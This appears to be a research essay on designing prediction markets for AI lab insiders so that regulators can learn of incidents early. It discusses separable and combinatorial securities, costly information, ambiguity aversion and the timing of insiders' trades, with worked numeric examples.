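In the running example, all four states open at 25 cents. Suppose *b* is $100 and the deployment insider, who knows that the company will deploy A, buys about 220 contracts on "AA or AB". They cost $161 in total, and the purchase raises their price from 50 to 90 cents. AA and AB now stand at 45 cents each, and BA and BB at 5 cents each. The price of an incident is still 50 cents, the sum of AB and BA. But a safeguards insider who knows that the safeguards fit B can see that AB is now nine times as likely as BB, and so has a reason to bet on an incident. Neither insider has had to think about a list of four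 states.

The subsidy also grows slowly with the number of states. If all *N* states start out equally likely, the organiser can lose at most *b* ln *N*. A market on ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 states, but its maximum loss is only ten times that of a market on one fact, or about $69,000 when *b* is $10,000.

The harder problem is computation, because the sum in the formula has a term for every state, and each additional fact doubles the number of terms. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, note that a complete market over very many outcomes cannot efficiently keep track of past trades. Restricting the bets does not necessarily help. In the related family of market makers studied in *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025), calculating prices is #P-hard even when traders can bet on only two events at a time,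 such as "A or B". This makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which no known method always does quickly. Ruberry mentions a shortcut that makes prices easier to compute but lets them become inconsistent, so that a trader can sometimes make a riskless profit.

An organiser with a short list of questions can ignore most of this. According to Hanson's *Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, combinatorial markets are easy to build for up to millions of numbers, which is enough to cover every combination of about twenty yes-or-no facts. A market on twenty well-chosen facts about one AI model therefore seems feasible. The organiser still has to choose those facts well, because completeness guarantees nothing about a fact left off the list.

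### One security that encodes every signal

If the organiser does know the signal structure, they can use one security instead of hundreds. Chen and colleagues construct this security by assigning a different power of ten to every signal that any trader might receive. The security pays the sum of the powers assigned to the signals the traders actually received. The running example has four possible signals, and the payoffs in cents are as follows.

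| True state | Deployment insider's signal | Safeguards insider's signal | Payoff | Incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | Company deploys A: 1 | Safeguards fit A: 100 | 101 | No |
| AB | Company deploys A: 1 | Safeguards fit B: 1,000 | 1,001 | Yes |
| BA | Company deploys B: 10 | Safeguards fit A: 100 | 110 | Yes |
| BB | Company deploys B: 10 | Safeguards fit B: 1,000 | 1,010 | No |

The security is additive and therefore separable, and Ostrovsky showed that separability rules out false consensus. It is also distinguishing, because no two states have the same payoff. Suppose the true state is AB. The market opens at the average of the four payoffs, 555.5 cents. The deployment insider knows that the payoff will be 101 or 1,001 and moves the price to 551. The safeguards insider infers that the company will deploy A and moves the price to 1,001. The organiser looks this number up in the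 table and finds that there will be an incident. The organiser could use the same price to answer any other question about the four states.

The payoffs have to be sums of this kind, and being easy to recognise is not enough. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* gives an example in which two traders settle on a price of 1.5 for a security worth 0, 1, 2 or 3, although both know it cannot be worth 1.5.

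Payoffs built from powers of ten simplify the proof but reward the insiders very unequally. Under the Brier rule, a trader's expected reward is proportional to the square of the price change. The deployment insider moves the price by 4.5 cents and the safeguards insider by 450, so the safeguards insider earns ten thousand times as much. If the stakes pay the safeguards insider $2,500, the deployment insider gets 25 cents for an equally necessary fact. Smaller numbers reduce the imbalance. Assigning 0 and 1 to the deployment signals and 0 and 2 to the safeguards signals still gives four different payoffs (0, 1, 2 and 3), but the rewards differ only by a factor of four. But the imbalance grows with the number of signals. With ten insiders who each know one independent yes-or-no fact, the most compact code of this kind uses the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the best-paid insider earns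 about 262,000 times as much as the worst-paid.

A more serious objection is that the security's payoff depends on the traders' signals, so the organiser must eventually learn those signals to settle it. Deploying the model reveals the company's choice of version, but which version the safeguards fit may never become public. Settling a contract on evidence such as an unpublished evaluation result would take an audit of the company's records. An organiser who can order that audit could order it at once and skip the market. The market is then worth running only if the answer is needed before an audit could finish, or if an audit is too expensive without some prior sign of a problem.

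The contract must also list in advance every signal that matters, including the alarming ones. An organiser who could write that list would already know what kinds of dangerous evidence the company might hold, and publishing the list could be hazardous. Chen and colleagues object more mildly that traders would find such a security unnatural. Ruberry doubts that real traders could work with one.

### Choosing the fewest natural contracts

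Real platforms offer several contracts on recognisable events. Chen and colleagues therefore consider an organiser who knows the signal structure and wants to choose, from a fixed menu, the fewest securities that together are informative about the events of interest. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. It remains NP-hard even when every contract pays $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise.

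The proof relies on a classic puzzle called set cover: given a collection of sets, find the fewest that together include every item. To see the connection, suppose an incident could happen by any of five routes, of which at most one is open. A single insider knows which route is open, if any. The organiser wants to know whether any route is open, but can offer only four contracts:

- one pays if the open route is 1, 2 or 3;
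- one pays if it is 2 or 4;
- one pays if it is 3 or 4;
- one pays if it is 4 or 5.

With only one trader there are no signals to pool, so any selection of contracts is separable, and the organiser only has to make sure it is distinguishing. Every price goes to zero if no route is open, so the organiser can recognise an open route only if at least one chosen contract pays on it. The selection must therefore cover all five routes, and the smallest that does is the contract on routes 1, 2 or 3 plus the contract on routes 4 or 5. The encyclopedia article *Set cover problem* uses the same numbers. Any set-cover puzzle can be turned into a market this way, so a fast method for choosing contracts would also be a fast method for set cover.

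Chen and colleagues infer that organisers will always have to accept some error, even if they could observe the signal structure perfectly. For an AI lab, this seems to be the smallest difficulty. A menu of twenty contracts has only about a million possible selections, and an organiser who ends up with seven contracts where five would do has wasted some money but lost no information. Misjudging the signal structure does much more damage, because the organiser may then choose contracts that give insiders nothing to trade on. The menu may also contain no informative selection, although Chen and colleagues assume that it contains one.

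### Policy questions

Even well-chosen contracts on single facts don't cover many of the questions a regulator would ask. *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) contrasts simple markets, where people trade on one variable at a time, with combinatorial markets, where they can trade on any joint or conditional probability. The difference matters for policy because a regulator wants to compare what would happen under different decisions.

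Suppose one contract pays $1 if a lab deploys a model this year and another pays $1 if there is an incident, and they trade at 50 and 10 cents. These prices are compatible with a 20 per cent chance of an incident if the lab deploys and none if it waits, but also with the reverse. A third contract, which pays $1 if the lab deploys and there is an incident, lets the organiser calculate both chances. If it trades at 8 cents, the chance of an incident is 0.08 / 0.5 = 16 per cent with deployment and 0.02 / 0.5 = 4 per cent without. Each further policy option or circumstance multiplies the number of combinations. Ten contracts on ten yes-or-no variables give ten probabilities, but answering every conditional question about those variables requires 1,023.

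Ledyard and colleagues tested both kinds of market in the laboratory, along with individuals who reported their forecasts separately. One of their two environments had three people and three yes-or-no variables, and so only eight possible states. Hanson takes laboratory experiments to confirm that combinatorial markets are feasible and accurate. Testing small groups is realistic, since few people at a lab may understand a given question, but a real policy question would involve many more variables.

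Conditional prices also become less trustworthy once somebody acts on them. Ruberry considers a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, choosing the one with the higher market probability of making a profit and cancelling all bets on the other. The market probabilities are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that the true chance for solar is only 1/3. If this trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, the bets on solar are void, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also falsely claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader earns an expected 2/9 of a unit of score for correcting the solar forecast.

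A regulator that approved whichever version of a model looked safer would create the same incentive. Ruberry shows that the decision maker can remove it by giving every option some chance of being chosen and adjusting the rewards to match. The regulator would then occasionally have to approve the version that traders rated more dangerous, which is hard to imagine.

### Markets that reveal part of the answer

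Informativeness is a demanding standard because it requires prices to reveal everything the traders know. A market that falls short may still reveal a good deal. Chen and colleagues point out that real prediction markets have often forecast well with a few simple contracts, and they consider this consistent with their theorems, which concern only full informativeness. They left a theory of partial informativeness to later work.

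A variation on the running example shows how one might measure it. Suppose an incident also happens if the model has some further capability, which a third insider knows about and which has a 20 per cent chance of being present. The organiser offers only the incident contract, and it opens at 60 cents. The third insider moves the price to $1 if the capability is present and to 50 cents if it is not. At 50 cents trading stops, as before, because neither the deployment insider nor the safeguards insider has a reason to trade. Pooling the three insiders' information would reduce the expected squared error of the forecast from 0.24 to zero, but the market reduces it only to 0.20, a sixth of the possible improvement. An organiser who saw only the 50-cent price could not tell whether the staff were truly uncertain or could work out the answer by combining what they knew.

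In 2013, Ruberry offered two explanations for why real markets succeed without special design. Their contracts may usually be partially informative, and perhaps even a random selection of contracts would capture a good deal of information. Alternatively, traders may exchange most of their information outside the market. For example, people who bet on an American election can read Nate Silver's published forecasts, and the price may mostly reflect how much they trust him.

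The second explanation offers little reassurance to someone designing a market for lab insiders. There is no published forecast of what an unreleased model can do, and staff who trade on confidential evidence can hardly explain their reasoning in public comments. They may talk to one another at work, which would pool their signals before any of them trades. But a market would add the most when the deployment and safeguards teams have not talked, and in those cases the choice of contracts matters a great deal.

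The table compares the designs, with *N* for the number of states.

| Design | What the organiser must know | Contracts needed | What the prices reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete market | Every relevant state | *N* − 1, or 1,023 for ten yes-or-no facts | The probability of every event, whoever knows what | Computing prices; traders must attend to all of them |
| Market that is always informative about one event | Every relevant state, and where the event happens | At least 511 if the event happens in half of 1,024 states | The probability of that event, whoever knows what | Nearly as large as a complete market in the worst case |
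| One security that encodes the signals | Every signal that each trader might receive | One | All the pooled information | Settlement may need an audit; rewards are very unequal |
| Fewest contracts from a natural menu | The signal structure and a menu that contains an informative selection | Two in the running example | The probability of the chosen events | Fails if the organiser is wrong about who knows what |
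| One contract on the event of interest | Only how to settle it | One | Anything from none to all of the pooled information | The organiser cannot tell how much is missing |

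## When nobody knows who holds which signal

The coded security and the short menu of natural contracts work only if the organiser knows the signal structure. A regulator outside an AI lab would know little about it, and might not know which employees have joined the market or what each has had the chance to see. The traders may misjudge what their colleagues know, or have no firm idea of the odds. There may also be important facts that nobody has thought of.

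A small mistake about who is trading can defeat a well-designed security. The compact code for the running example pays $1 if the company deploys B, plus $2 if the safeguards fit B. The organiser designed it for the deployment insider and the safeguards insider. Suppose that a tester trades instead of the safeguards insider, and that the tester ran a compatibility check and learned only whether the two versions match. Suppose also that everyone initially thinks a mismatch is more likely than a match.

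| True state | Incident? | Probability | Payoff | Deployment insider cannot rule out | Tester cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | No | 1/8 | $0 | AA, AB | AA, BB |
| BA | Yes | 3/8 | $1 | BA, BB | AB, BA |
| AB | Yes | 3/8 | $2 | AA, AB | AB, BA |
| BB | No | 1/8 | $3 | BA, BB | AA, BB |

If the company will deploy A, the deployment insider expects the security to pay 1/4 × $0 + 3/4 × $2 = $1.50. If it will deploy B, the insider expects 3/4 × $1 + 1/4 × $3 = $1.50. The tester also expects $1.50, both after a match (an even chance of $0 or $3) and after a mismatch (an even chance of $1 or $2). The market opens at $1.50, so nobody trades, even though the tester already knows whether there will be an incident. A plain incident contract would have revealed the answer in one trade.

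These payoffs, probabilities and signals come from an example in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, a working paper on what an organiser can achieve without knowing anything about the signal structure.

### Single securities that work whoever knows what

Apart from a security that pays the same in every state, only two kinds of single security aggregate information under every signal structure in which traders' pooled information identifies the state. One is the Arrow–Debreu security. The other pays a low amount in one state, a high amount in another, and the same amount in between in every other state.

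To see why the three-payoff security works, suppose it pays $0 in one state, $2 in another and $1 in all others, and the traders have settled on a price of 60 cents. In any state except the $0 state, at least one trader can rule out the $0 state, because otherwise the traders' pooled information would not identify the true state. That trader knows the security pays at least $1 and would buy. So the traders could all accept 60 cents only if they were certain of the $0 state, but then they would value the security at $0 and reject that price. The same reasoning excludes every price between $1 and $2. If they settle on exactly $1, the true state can be neither the $0 state nor the $2 state, because some trader can tell those two apart and would disagree with the price in either one.

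Any other security has four states in which two payoffs are lower than the other two. The paper gives formulas for a prior and two traders' signals that make the market stall on those four states. The table above is one example.

The securities that always work reveal very little. From the price of an Arrow–Debreu security, the organiser learns only whether one particular state is true. A complete market reveals the probability of every event under every signal structure because each security has its own price. In the original running example, with four equally likely states and the two original insiders, the incident contract is a bundle of two Arrow–Debreu securities, one on AB and one on BA. If the organiser sells them separately, each opens at 25 cents. A deployment insider who knows the company will deploy A raises AB to 50 cents and lowers BA to zero, and the safeguards insider can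 then work out the true state. In the bundle, the rise and the fall cancel, so the price stays at 50 cents.

An organiser who wants a guarantee that holds for every signal structure therefore has to offer many separate contracts, sometimes hundreds for one event. The guarantee for a single Arrow–Debreu security is also narrow, because the security must pay in exactly one state, and a state describes everything that matters to the market, including what the traders know about one another. A contract on "the model has the capability and its safeguards fail" pays in a single state only if those two facts are all that matters. If it also matters whether the evaluations team has briefed the safeguards team, the contract pays in two states and the guarantee no longer applies.

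### When traders can look for more evidence

Employees who notice that a price seems stuck can run another test or read another document instead of waiting for the price to move. The paper adds this option to Ostrovsky's model by letting each trader buy a signal before trading, with more informative signals costing more.

Suppose the true state in the table is AA, and the deployment insider can pay for a test that always passes in AA and passes half the time in each of the other states. The insider knows the state is AA or AB. The test passes, which raises the insider's probability of AA from 1/4 to 2/5, and the insider lowers the price from $1.50 to $1.20. The tester knows the state is AA or BB. If the state were BB, the insider would know that the company will deploy B, and a pass would leave the insider's estimate at $1.50. The tester therefore infers from the $1.20 price that the state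 is AA, and moves the price to zero.

The weak test was enough because it only had to break the tie. But under the Brier rule, the tester earns 1.2² = 1.44 units of score and pays nothing, while the insider who paid for the test earns only 1.5² − 1.2² = 0.81, minus the cost of the test. So each trader has some reason to wait for somebody else to investigate.

The market aggregates information in every equilibrium if, wherever it might stall, at least one trader would profit from buying a signal. A security that pays a different amount in every state meets this condition under any signal structure, provided signals are cheap enough. When signals are cheap, traders stop buying them only once each trader is nearly certain of the payoff. Because every state has a different payoff, each trader is then nearly certain of the state, and traders who agree on the price must be nearly certain of the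 same state. That state must be the true one, because otherwise at least one trader could tell the two apart and would disagree.

The market improves suddenly as the cost of a signal falls. In the $0-to-$3 example, with a standard cost function, nobody buys a signal while the unit cost is above 4.5. Just below 4.5, a trader buys one, and the market goes from stalled to exactly right. A poll averaging the two traders' opinions would improve only gradually.

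Some securities can fail at any signal cost above zero. These securities pay the same amount in two states, and in two other states they pay either more in both or less in both. The incident contract is one of them, since it pays nothing in AA and BB and $1 in AB and BA. Suppose incidents are rare, with AB and BA each having probability 0.005 and AA and BB each 0.495. The deployment and safeguards insiders both value the contract at one cent whichever signals they hold, though together they could identify the one case in a hundred where an incident is coming. At $10,000 per unit of Brier score, even an investigation that showed for certain whether an incident was coming would earn only $99 on average. If the probability of an incident were one in a thousand, it would earn about $10, and for any investigation cost above zero, a low enough probability would make investigating unprofitable.

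A market stuck at one cent counts as very accurate by the paper's measure, which is based on the average distance between the price and the truth. A regulator worried about catastrophes would disagree, because it set up the market to find the rare case.

The paper concludes that almost all securities aggregate information when it is cheap, because a randomly chosen list of payoffs almost never contains two equal numbers. But payoffs on real platforms are not chosen at random. A yes-or-no contract has only two possible payoffs, and nearly every event worth trading on can happen, or fail to happen, in more than one state, so the contract pays the same amount in at least two states. The result therefore does not cover most of the contracts an organiser could offer.

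### Whether lab staff could investigate cheaply

Some investigation inside a lab takes almost no effort. The deployment insider could ask a colleague which version the safeguards fit, or look it up in a shared document. Running an automated test again might take an hour and a little computing time. Abaluck's proposed AI evaluators could probably check one more file with even less effort.

The most important questions seem more expensive to answer. Finding out whether a model helps novices with laboratory work may need a controlled trial that lasts months, and no single trader would pay for that to win a few thousand dollars. Employees who investigate also take a personal risk, because opening files outside their own project leaves a record that they may have to explain to a manager. An organiser who wants staff to investigate would need the lab's permission, and would perhaps have to pay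 for tests directly instead of relying on trading profits.

*Information (non)aggregation in markets with costly signal acquisition* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2018) varied the cost of signals across six treatments in laboratory markets and found that the markets failed to aggregate information when it was costly. Participants who had information traded better, but not by enough to cover what they had paid for it. *The Costly Wisdom of Inattentive Crowds* (Bloedel and Segal) finds that prediction markets are an ideal way to buy costly information from risk-neutral people, but that no mechanism comes close to the ideal when people are risk-averse. Most employees with a mortgage are probably risk-averse.

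### Traders who distrust their own probabilities

All of these results assume that each trader assigns one exact probability to every state. Few people could honestly do that for an event that has never happened. In *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2024) study ambiguity-averse traders, who consider a range of probabilities and judge each trade by the one that makes it look worst.

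A trader who can only narrow the probability to a range, and who avoids trades that might lose money on average, leaves the price alone when it falls within that range. Suppose an insider puts the chance of an incident somewhere between 1 and 5 per cent, and a contract that pays $1 if the incident happens trades at 3 cents. Buying loses money on average if the chance is 1 per cent, and selling loses money if it is 5 per cent, so the insider doesn't trade. If the price were 10 cents, the insider would sell until it fell to 5 cents.

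Galanis and colleagues show how this can make even an Arrow–Debreu security fail, using Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Their example has three possible outcomes: Leave wins, Remain wins, or the government cancels the vote. One trader, an official, knows only whether the government has cancelled the vote, and the other, a pollster, knows only whether Remain has won. The security pays $1 if Leave wins. The traders' priors range from one that gives Leave no chance to one that gives each outcome a one-third chance.

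Suppose Leave wins and the market opened at zero. The official knows the vote went ahead, and so puts the chance of Leave between zero and a half. Zero is within that range, so the official leaves the price there. The official would have done the same after a cancellation, so the pollster learns nothing and, for a similar reason, also leaves the price at zero. The price never moves, although the two traders together know that Leave has won. They would have succeeded with any higher opening price, because the official would then have moved the price to zero after a cancellation. The pollster could therefore have inferred from a different trade, or from no trade, that the vote went ahead.

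This failure is easy to avoid, because no sensible market maker opens at exactly zero. But Galanis and colleagues also construct examples in which the market fails at several opening prices, and others in which it fails even though no trader's prior rules out the truth. An organiser who knows nothing about the right answer can therefore affect the market's answer just by choosing the opening price.

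Ambiguity aversion also makes the parity problem in the running example much harder to dismiss, because the problem no longer depends on an exactly balanced prior. With exact beliefs, a slight imbalance in the prior was enough to make the deployment insider quote 51 cents or 50. Suppose instead that the insider's range is 45 to 57 cents if the company will deploy A and 44 to 56 cents if it will deploy B. A price of 50.5 cents lies within both ranges, so the insider does not trade in either case.

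### Strongly separable securities

The remedy is to use securities that somebody can trade without relying on probabilities. Galanis and colleagues call a security strongly separable if, for any price and any public information that leaves only states in which that price is wrong, some trader in at least one of those states knows for certain whether the security is worth more or less than the price. They prove that these securities, and no others, always aggregate traders' information when traders are ambiguity-averse.

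In the referendum example, a security that pays $1 if the vote goes ahead passes the test, because the official always knows what it is worth. But the organiser cannot learn from it whether Leave wins.

An organiser who knows the signal structure can build a strongly separable security that reveals everything. They give each of one trader's signals a whole number, then divide the gaps between those numbers according to the next trader's signals, and so on. In the running example, the deployment insider's signal might be worth $1 for A and $2 for B, with another 50 cents if the safeguards fit B, so the four states pay $1, $1.50, $2 and $2.50. The compact code that pays $0 to $3 has the same structure, so it would also work if the traders it was designed for were ambiguity-averse.

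When there are at least three states, no security is strongly separable under every signal structure unless it pays the same in every state. Even the Arrow–Debreu security loses its universal guarantee. Galanis and colleagues point out that a security may work well for years and then fail because different people have started trading it.

Their proof concerns one security at a time. It does not seem to apply to a combinatorial market over all the states, because the prices in such a market form one probability distribution. A trader who has ruled out a state would trade against any positive price on it, however vague their other beliefs are. The only distribution that no trader would trade against therefore puts all the probability on the true state.

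### The experiment

Galanis and colleagues tested their theory in Paris in February 2019 with 288 participants, who traded in pairs for 12 rounds. In each round a computer drew a ball from an imaginary urn of 90 red, green and blue balls. One member of the pair learned whether the ball was blue, and the other learned whether it was green. They then took turns to forecast the value of a security worth either 0 or 100, and earned money under the Brier version of the market scoring rule. Each round had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each forecast, and rounds lasted between 4 and 21 forecasts.

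The experiment had eight treatments with 36 participants each, which combined three choices:

- The participants knew that the urn held 30 balls of each colour, or knew only ranges, such as 0 to 30 red balls and 20 to 70 of each other colour.
- The security paid if the ball was red (an Arrow–Debreu security), or if it was red or green (a strongly separable one).
- The market opened at 0 or at 50.

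A red ball was the hard case because neither participant could identify it alone. With the Arrow–Debreu security and an opening price of 0, the median final forecast missed the true value by 30 points when participants knew the contents of the urn and by 50 when they did not (p = 0.001). With the strongly separable security, knowing the contents made no significant difference for any colour.

The evidence on opening prices is much weaker. The theory predicts that for a red ball, an unknown urn and the Arrow–Debreu security, opening at 0 will give worse results than opening at 50, but the median error was 50 points in both cases. The only effect Galanis and colleagues report is that opening at 50 gave worse results for blue balls, and it was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The security is worth 0 when the ball is blue, so a market that opens at 0 starts at the correct price. The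 effect therefore looks more like ordinary anchoring than the mechanism in the theory.

The comparison between the two securities is also biased in favor of the strongly separable one. The participant who knew whether the ball was blue always knew what that security was worth, so the pair only had to share that answer, whereas the Arrow–Debreu security required them to combine two facts. Participants also missed by 30 points with an urn whose contents they knew, where the theory for exact beliefs predicts no error, so ambiguity aversion explains only part of the error.

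### Facts that a trader has not considered

A trader may also lack the concept needed to understand a colleague's trade. *Updating Awareness and Information Aggregation* (Galanis and Kotronis, 2021) gives the example of someone who has never heard of interest rates and sees another trader sell. The sale might reflect news that rates will rise, but this person cannot infer that. Similarly, a safeguards tester at a lab who has never considered that a model might behave differently under evaluation could fail to understand a jump in the incident price.

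The puzzled trader may decide that the other trader made a mistake and ignore the price, in which case the market should not be expected to aggregate their information. Alternatively, the trader may work out what the other must have been thinking about. Galanis and Kotronis prove that traders eventually agree if they can always do this and add just enough to their picture of the world to explain the price. If the security is also separable, they agree on the correct price. The proof covers only traders who look no further ahead than the current trade.

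This is a weaker requirement than common knowledge of the whole signal structure. Under a mild condition, though, traders become aware only of things that some other trader was already aware of, so trading can spread an idea from one employee to the rest but will not reveal a hazard that none of them has imagined.

### Learning enough of the structure first

Most of these negative results are worst cases. They show that a security would fail under some combination of signal structure and prior, but nobody has shown that such combinations are common inside AI labs, where several people often know the same fact and evidence from different teams often supports the same conclusion. Almost any change to a prior that causes failure also restores aggregation, unless traders later reach beliefs at which the market stalls. If traders can easily investigate for themselves, securities with a different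 payoff in every state avoid these stalls too.

The worst cases seem worth taking seriously for yes-or-no contracts about AI incidents. It is ordinary for one team to know the release plan and another to know the state of the safeguards. When events are rare, the rewards for investigating them are tiny. And when probabilities are vague, there is a wide band of prices at which nobody trades, whereas with precise probabilities this would take an exact coincidence.

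The organiser does not need to know the whole signal structure, as Ostrovsky's test for separability shows. The test assigns a number to each signal a trader might receive. If the traders' pooled information settles whether a yes-or-no contract pays, the contract is separable exactly when some choice of numbers gives the received signals a positive total in every state where it pays and a negative total in every state where it does not. The incident contract fails this test when only the deployment and safeguards insiders trade. It passes if the compatibility tester joins them, because the organiser can assign +1 to a mismatch, −1 to a match and 0 to every other signal.

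Extra traders can always be given zeros in this way, and a trader who knows more than expected can keep the numbers for the cruder signal. So a contract that passes with the people the organiser is sure of will still pass if others join or turn out to be better informed. It may fail if someone the design depends on stays away, as the safeguards insider did with the coded security. The organiser therefore needs a list of the people who will certainly trade and the facts each will certainly know.

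The organiser could list who is likely to hold each signal by asking the lab which jobs give access to each fact. The lab could work this out from project assignments, file permissions and the names of those who sign off evaluations. These records show what a person could have seen without disclosing what they saw, so a lab might share them more readily than evaluation results. The organiser could then recruit at least one trader for each fact, and preferably two in case one leaves or loses interest. A trial contract on a completed internal test, whose result some of the traders already know, would show whether informed people trade. The organiser would have to repeat the process as staff change teams.

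With such a list, the safest design is often one contract for each fact, like the earlier pair on which version the company deploys and which version the safeguards fit. Each contract is strongly separable because somebody always knows what it is worth. To learn from the prices, traders must also know roughly what the others know, but telling them this makes it easier to guess who made a trade. Letting staff propose contracts would help with facts the organiser has overlooked, if at least one employee has thought of them.

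AI evaluators would make it much easier to map who holds which signal, because the organiser could decide which files each one reads. But if one evaluator could read everything, the market would have no information to pool, so dividing the files among several evaluators makes sense only if the lab insists on keeping some files apart.

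## Whether insiders reveal their signals early or late

The organiser can use a list of who knows what to decide whom to recruit, but those people may still choose to trade late. Even for a separable security, Ostrovsky's theorem guarantees a correct price only in the long run, and a regulator gains little from learning of a danger the day after deployment. The organiser therefore also needs to know which evidence insiders would reveal at once and which they would hold back.

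### Substitutes and complements

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, traced the difference to how the value of one signal changes once another is known. The value of a signal, written *V*, is the expected score of someone who forecasts with it. Signals *A* and *B* are substitutes if *B* adds less for a forecaster who already has *A* than for one who has nothing:

*V*(*A* and *B*) − *V*(*A*) ≤ *V*(*B*) − *V*(nothing).

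Two signals are substitutes if knowing one makes the other less useful, and complements if it makes the other more useful. For a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a cloudy sky and a barometer reading are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together and the commuter needs both numbers to tell whether they are close.

Whether two signals are substitutes or complements is a different question from whether they are correlated. In the running example, suppose the company is equally likely to deploy either version, and the safeguards fit the deployed version 70 per cent of the time. The two insiders' facts are then correlated. For predicting an incident, they are complements, because either fact alone leaves the chance at 30 per cent, while both together determine whether an incident will happen. For predicting which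 version the company will deploy, the same facts are substitutes, because the safeguards insider has only an imperfect indication of what the deployment insider already knows. Chen and Waggoner proved that independent signals are complements under both the logarithmic and the Brier rule.

### Three trades

In the smallest market where timing matters, Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. Bob trades only once, so he reports honestly, and Alice does the same on her last trade. As long as she can infer Bob's signal from his trade, the final price reflects both signals, whatever she reported first. Their combined expected profit is therefore fixed, and Alice's best first report is the one that minimizes Bob's share, as *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) shows.

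Kong and Schoenebeck work out the split under the logarithmic rule, where a trader's expected payment equals the information that the trade adds about the outcome. The uncertainty about an event with probability *p*, measured in bits, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is one bit for an even chance and zero for a certainty. By revealing first, Alice earns the amount by which her signal reduces this uncertainty when nobody knows Bob's signal, written *I*(*X*ᴀ; *W*). By waiting, she earns the reduction when Bob's signal is already in the price, written *I*(*X*ᴀ; *W* | *X*ʙ). At stakes of $10,000 per unit of logarithmic score, one bit is worth $6,931.

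Suppose Alice knows which version the company will deploy and Bob knows which version the safeguards fit. Assume the company will deploy B with probability 0.6 and, independently, the safeguards fit B with probability 0.6. The two versions then differ with probability 0.48. Alice's information changes that probability to 0.4 or 0.6, so revealing it first earns her *H*(0.48) − *H*(0.6) = 0.999 − 0.971 = 0.028 bits, or $193. If she waits, Bob moves the price to 40 or 60 cents. She infers from the price which version the safeguards fit and moves it to zero or $1, which earns her *H*(0.6) = 0.971 bits, or $6,730. With odds of 51 to 49 on each fact, she would earn about $2 by going first and $6,929 by waiting.

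When Alice's evidence overlaps with Bob's, her choice reverses and she does better by revealing first. Suppose a contract pays if a later audit finds a dangerous capability, which everyone thinks is 10 per cent likely. Alice and Bob have each run a test that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Alice now earns $727 by revealing first and $592 by waiting, because Bob's trade tends to move the price part of the way that her own trade would have moved it.

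| What Alice and Bob know | Alice reveals first | Alice waits |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed version; version the safeguards fit (60–40 odds) | $193 | $6,730 |
| Whether a capability is present; whether its safeguards fail (even odds, incident needs both) | $2,158 | $3,466 |
| Two separate tests for one capability | $727 | $592 |
| The same test result | $727 | $0 |

### From three trades to many

Chen and Waggoner proved that the pattern holds for any number of traders. If the signals are substitutes in a strict and strong sense, every trader reveals everything almost at once, in every equilibrium and whatever the order of trading. If they are complements in the same sense, every trader holds everything back for as long as possible. The trader whose final turn comes earliest reveals at that turn, and the others reveal nothing before it. This second result applies to equilibria in which no trader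 relies on a threat they would not carry out.

Each result has a partial converse. If signals are not strong substitutes, then for some order of trading, no equilibrium has immediate revelation. If they are not strong complements, then for some group of traders and order of trading, no equilibrium has full delay. All four results assume that traders can infer one another's signals from the price. Exact parity violates this assumption because Bob's trade reveals nothing about his signal, so Alice gains nothing by waiting for it.

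The word "strong" means that the inequality must also hold when a trader reveals only part of a signal, or a deliberately blurred version of it. Much real evidence would fail that test. For example, an employee might have read a widely shared test report and also know a release date that matters only alongside a colleague's finding. That employee would bet on the report immediately and keep quiet about the date. Kong and Schoenebeck mention that the owner of even one bit of information can want to release part of it at once and the rest at the end. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) handles such mixed cases by treating Alice's first trade as a choice of how much to let Bob infer.

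### Which kind of evidence labs hold

Several people at a lab probably see an alarming evaluation result, including those who ran the evaluation and the manager who signed it off. Their signals are nearly identical, so whoever trades first takes most of the reward. Someone who is the only person to have seen the result today may expect it to circulate next week, which also gives them a reason to trade early. On this view, a market would quickly reveal the most obvious warnings.

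One team may have found a capability while another has found a weakness in the safeguards. A contract that pays only if both exist is separable, so its price will eventually be right, but separability does not prevent delay. As the table shows, the capability team does better by waiting for the safeguards team to trade first, and the safeguards team has the same reason to wait.

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) studies this standoff in a market where Alice and Bob trade once each and Alice chooses who goes first. She chooses to go first when their signals are independent given the outcome, as with two separate tests, but lets Bob go first when the signals are unconditionally independent, as with two unrelated facts. On an open platform, where nobody assigns the turns, two people with complementary facts would each wait for the other to trade.

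Having several people who know each fact does little to encourage early trading. In the 60–40 example, everyone on the deployment team would rather trade just after the safeguards team than before it. If *n* of them know the fact and are equally likely to be quickest, each expects $6,730 / *n* from waiting, which is more than the $193 from going first unless *n* is at least 35.

So a market would probably reveal a single alarming result early, but it would reveal a danger late if the evidence were split between teams. This delay is a serious weakness, because whistleblowing also tends to miss dangers of that kind.

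### Bluffing

An insider who wants to profit from a colleague's ignorance can also mislead that colleague. *Bluffing and strategic reticence in prediction markets* (2007) distinguishes reticence (hiding information) from bluffing (trading against it to mislead others). Conitzer's bluff, described earlier, works on a trusting colleague, and Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues calculated what happens when the colleague expects a bluff.

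In their example, Alice and Bob each see the result of a different coin toss, and the market is on whether both coins landed heads. The capability and safeguards contract has the same structure. Alice could open only by trading honestly or by trading as if her coin were heads. With fair coins, their formula has her trade honestly two-thirds of the time. In the lab version, she moves the price to 50 cents whenever the capability is present and a third of the time when it is absent. One in four of these rises is therefore a false alarm, and the true chance of an incident after a rise is 37.5 per cent. Bob allows for this, so if he knows that the safeguards fail, he raises the price to 75 cents instead of $1. Alice then corrects it to $1 or zero.

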